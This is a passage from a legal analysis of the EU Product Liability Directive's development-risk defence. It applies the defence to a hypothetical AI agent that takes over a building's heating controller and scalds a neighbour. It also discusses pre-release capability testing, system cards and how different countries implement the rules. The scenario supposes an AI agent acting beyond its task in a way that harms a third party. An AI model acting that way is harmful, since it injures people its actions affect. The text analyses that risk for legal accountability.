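The neighbour's case would be weaker if a criminal had told the agent to attack the building, because the developer would argue that crime is not a foreseeable use. Recital 31 includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", which hardly describes a deliberate attack. The neighbour could answer that the developer had foreseen such attacks, because it tested for them. If the court found a defect, Article 13 would not allow the developer's liability to be reduced because the criminal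 was also to blame.

If the agent had only explained how to reset the controller and the tenant had reset it herself, the claim might fail completely, because information isn't a product under recital 13. In the *Krone* case of 2021, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper with a wrong health tip was not a defective product, although a reader had followed the tip and been hurt. Wagner argues that the same applies to a chatbot that gives grossly wrong medical advice. By that reasoning, many of the biological harms that developers test for could fall outside the directive, because the model mainly gives advice.

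### Could better elicitation have found it?

If the neighbour proves her case, the developer has to show that nobody could have discovered the defect. The developer tested the agent on 40 simulated controllers, with simple tools, and the agent failed on all of them. These results show only what one company's tests found, so the court would ask what the best available methods could have found.

| What brought the ability out | Knowledge counts up to release (1985 rule) | Knowledge counts while the developer has control |
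| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary request, on most attempts | Defence fails | Defence fails |
| A tool that was public before January | Defence fails | Defence fails |
| A tool published in April | Defence could succeed | Defence probably fails, because the developer could have retested the agent before July |
| A tool that one outside team kept secret | Defence could succeed | Defence could succeed |
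| A method that nobody had invented before the accident | Defence could succeed | Defence could succeed |

The example belongs in the first row if the agent usually does this when somebody asks it to fix the app. The developer could have discovered that without any new science, but didn't think of the test that would have shown it.

Suppose the agent does it only once in ten million requests. If the developer ran 100,000 tests before release, it had about a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour. It could reasonably argue that "could be discovered" must mean by a search that somebody could actually carry out. But if users send the agent ten million requests a day, the behaviour would occur about once a day. By July, a developer that monitored its service would have had many chances to notice, so it becomes harder to claim that nobody could have known the longer the developer keeps control of the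 agent.

The directive doesn't specify how much money or time the imagined search may take. Since industry practice is irrelevant, a developer can't defend itself just by showing that it tested as much as its competitors. Taken literally, the test also means the defence would fail whenever somebody could have brought the ability out with tools that existed at the time, however much money or time that took.

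A court could get better evidence by having the search repeated. Five expert teams who haven't heard about the accident could each spend a month on the January version of the agent, using only tools that were public by a chosen date. If a competent team had a 50% chance of finding the ability, all five would fail only about 3% of the time, so five failures would be good evidence for the developer. The experiment is possible only if the developer has kept the January version.

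### The card as evidence for both sides

| Part of the card | How the neighbour could use it | How the developer could use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The statement that the agent lacks the ability | It raised the level of safety that people could expect | It shows that the developer had looked for the ability |
| The list of tests | Nobody tried an ordinary request on real equipment | The tests matched the best methods known in January |
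| Results from outside testers | A higher score elsewhere shows that better elicitation existed | Failure by independent experts suggests that the ability was out of reach |
| A warning that testing may have missed something | The developer knew about the risk | Little use, because warnings don't make a defective product safe |

The last row comes from recital 31, under which a company can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. Companies therefore have one less reason to pad their system cards.

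Developers bear the burden of proof, so they have a reason to write precise system cards. A card that records the tools, the number of attempts and the budget can help a developer prove what testing could have found at release, which a sentence like "very capable but below our threshold" cannot do. A card describes only one date, so a developer of a hosted model would also need records of later tests.

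If the developer's internal records show that its staff had seen the agent take over a controller, the defence fails, because someone had already discovered the defect. The neighbour's right to disclosure could therefore decide the case.

The legal result need not match a judgement about whether the ability was unexpected. If the developer had registered a 2% chance that anybody would demonstrate the ability by July, and an expert panel had agreed, the agent's behaviour would be unexpected under a 5% threshold, whichever standard one used. The neighbour could still win, because a better test would have found the ability. If she had been on holiday that week, the ability would have been just as surprising, but she would have had no claim.

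### Which countries allow the defence

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By late summer, according to Reed Smith, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and 12 others had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

The Bundestag, the lower house of Germany's parliament, went on to pass the law in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria is late. The public consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

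| Country | Progress | The defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungary | Adopted in December 2025 | Limited for medicines used as instructed |
| Lithuania and Croatia | Adopted in June and July 2026 | No exception reported |
| Germany | Passed by the Bundestag in October 2026 | Kept, except for products of genetic engineering |
| Finland | Draft in late summer 2026 | Excluded |

Luxembourg also excluded the defence under the 1985 directive. Under Article 18(1), a state can keep such an exclusion if it notifies the Commission by the deadline. A new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of products, proportionate, and justified by a public interest such as safety or health. The state must also notify the Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion. A government that wanted to remove the defence only for AI models could try this route.

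If the agent had scalded someone living in Helsinki, the developer could not use the defence, because Finnish law does not allow it. EU rules on cross-border cases usually apply the law of the country where the injured person lives, provided the company sold the product there. The developer could therefore owe damages in Finland but nothing in Germany for the same accident.

In countries that miss the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Courts have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they can't rewrite it, so some victims may have fewer rights until their parliaments implement the directive. The drafts also differ, with Finland and Sweden proposing to drop the word "excessive" from the rule about difficulties of proof, which could make the rule easier for claimants to use.

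### Should AI developers have the defence?

In a discussion of the Commission's 2022 proposal for the directive, Izquierdo Grau argues that lawmakers should remove the defence for products that contain AI, or that courts should interpret it very narrowly. The argument is that AI behaves unpredictably, products are becoming more autonomous, and connected products have undiscovered security flaws. If a company could call each of these an undiscoverable risk, people injured by AI might get no compensation. Most participants in the Commission's consultation, however, opposed removing the defence.

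Wagner's evidence to the German parliament contains a reply to this article, though it doesn't address the article itself. Wagner knows of no case in 40 years of a producer successfully using the defence under German product liability law. One reason is that the defence doesn't cover manufacturing faults. Another is that courts judge a product by the safety people could expect when the company released it, so later safety technology doesn't make an old product defective. On this view, the defence is too narrow to leave many victims without compensation.

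The German record is reassuring, but it comes mostly from products that don't acquire new uses through prompting. It also supports the case for abolishing the defence, because if the defence almost never succeeds, losing it should cost companies very little. German insurers, who have a stake in the matter, welcomed the decision to keep it, so they presumably think it has some value.

Wagner's genetic-engineering example also raises a problem for the case against an AI exception. German law denies the defence for certain products containing genetically modified organisms because, Wagner says, their risks are particularly hard to predict. That description fits frontier AI models at least as well. Wagner sees no reason to extend the exception to other fields and thinks any exclusion should cover all producers equally, but the directive doesn't allow a country like Germany to introduce one that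 broad.

The best argument for keeping the defence is that making a developer pay for a defect nobody could have found doesn't improve its testing. But liability could still affect how quickly a developer releases a model, how widely it sells the model and how much insurance it buys. A developer can also spread the cost over millions of customers, which an injured person can't do.

Secrecy can lower what outsiders expect of a model. It could also make the defence easier to use, because the court considers only knowledge that was accessible. Court-ordered disclosure reduces this problem only for the records of the company being sued.

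The rule about control already removes most of the defence for hosted models, but it could favour a company that publishes its model's weights as part of its business. The company can offer a new version, but it can't change the copies that people have downloaded. A court might decide that those copies left the company's control on release day, so that a tool published three months later would not count against it. The company would then, oddly, have a better defence than a developer that kept the power to fix its model.

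Wider AI liability rules are also back under discussion. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue under national law for harms outside product liability, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back. One Green member compared AI to a faulty phone charger, saying that if a charger explodes in your house, "we never call it innovative".

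### State-of-the-art rules in the United States

Lawyers often call the European defence the "state-of-the-art" defence, as Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) do. In the United States, where product liability is mainly state law, the phrase covers several different rules. It can refer to what scientists knew, what was technically feasible, or what the industry normally did.

New Jersey's Supreme Court took the strictest position in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), when it refused to let asbestos companies argue that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. Two years later, in a drug case, it limited that ruling to its facts. California's Supreme Court let an asbestos manufacturer present evidence for the same argument in 1991.

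The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, limits liability for bad design and missing warnings to foreseeable risks. The injured person must show that the manufacturer knew or should have known about the risk. Some states give companies more protection. Arizona has a complete defence for designs that matched the state of the art when the company first sold the product, while Colorado presumes that such a product was not defective.

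In a state that follows the Restatement, the scalded neighbour would have to prove that developers should have foreseen what the agent did, whereas in Germany the developer would have to prove that nobody could have discovered it. She might also have to argue that the agent is a product. American courts have not settled that question, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed.
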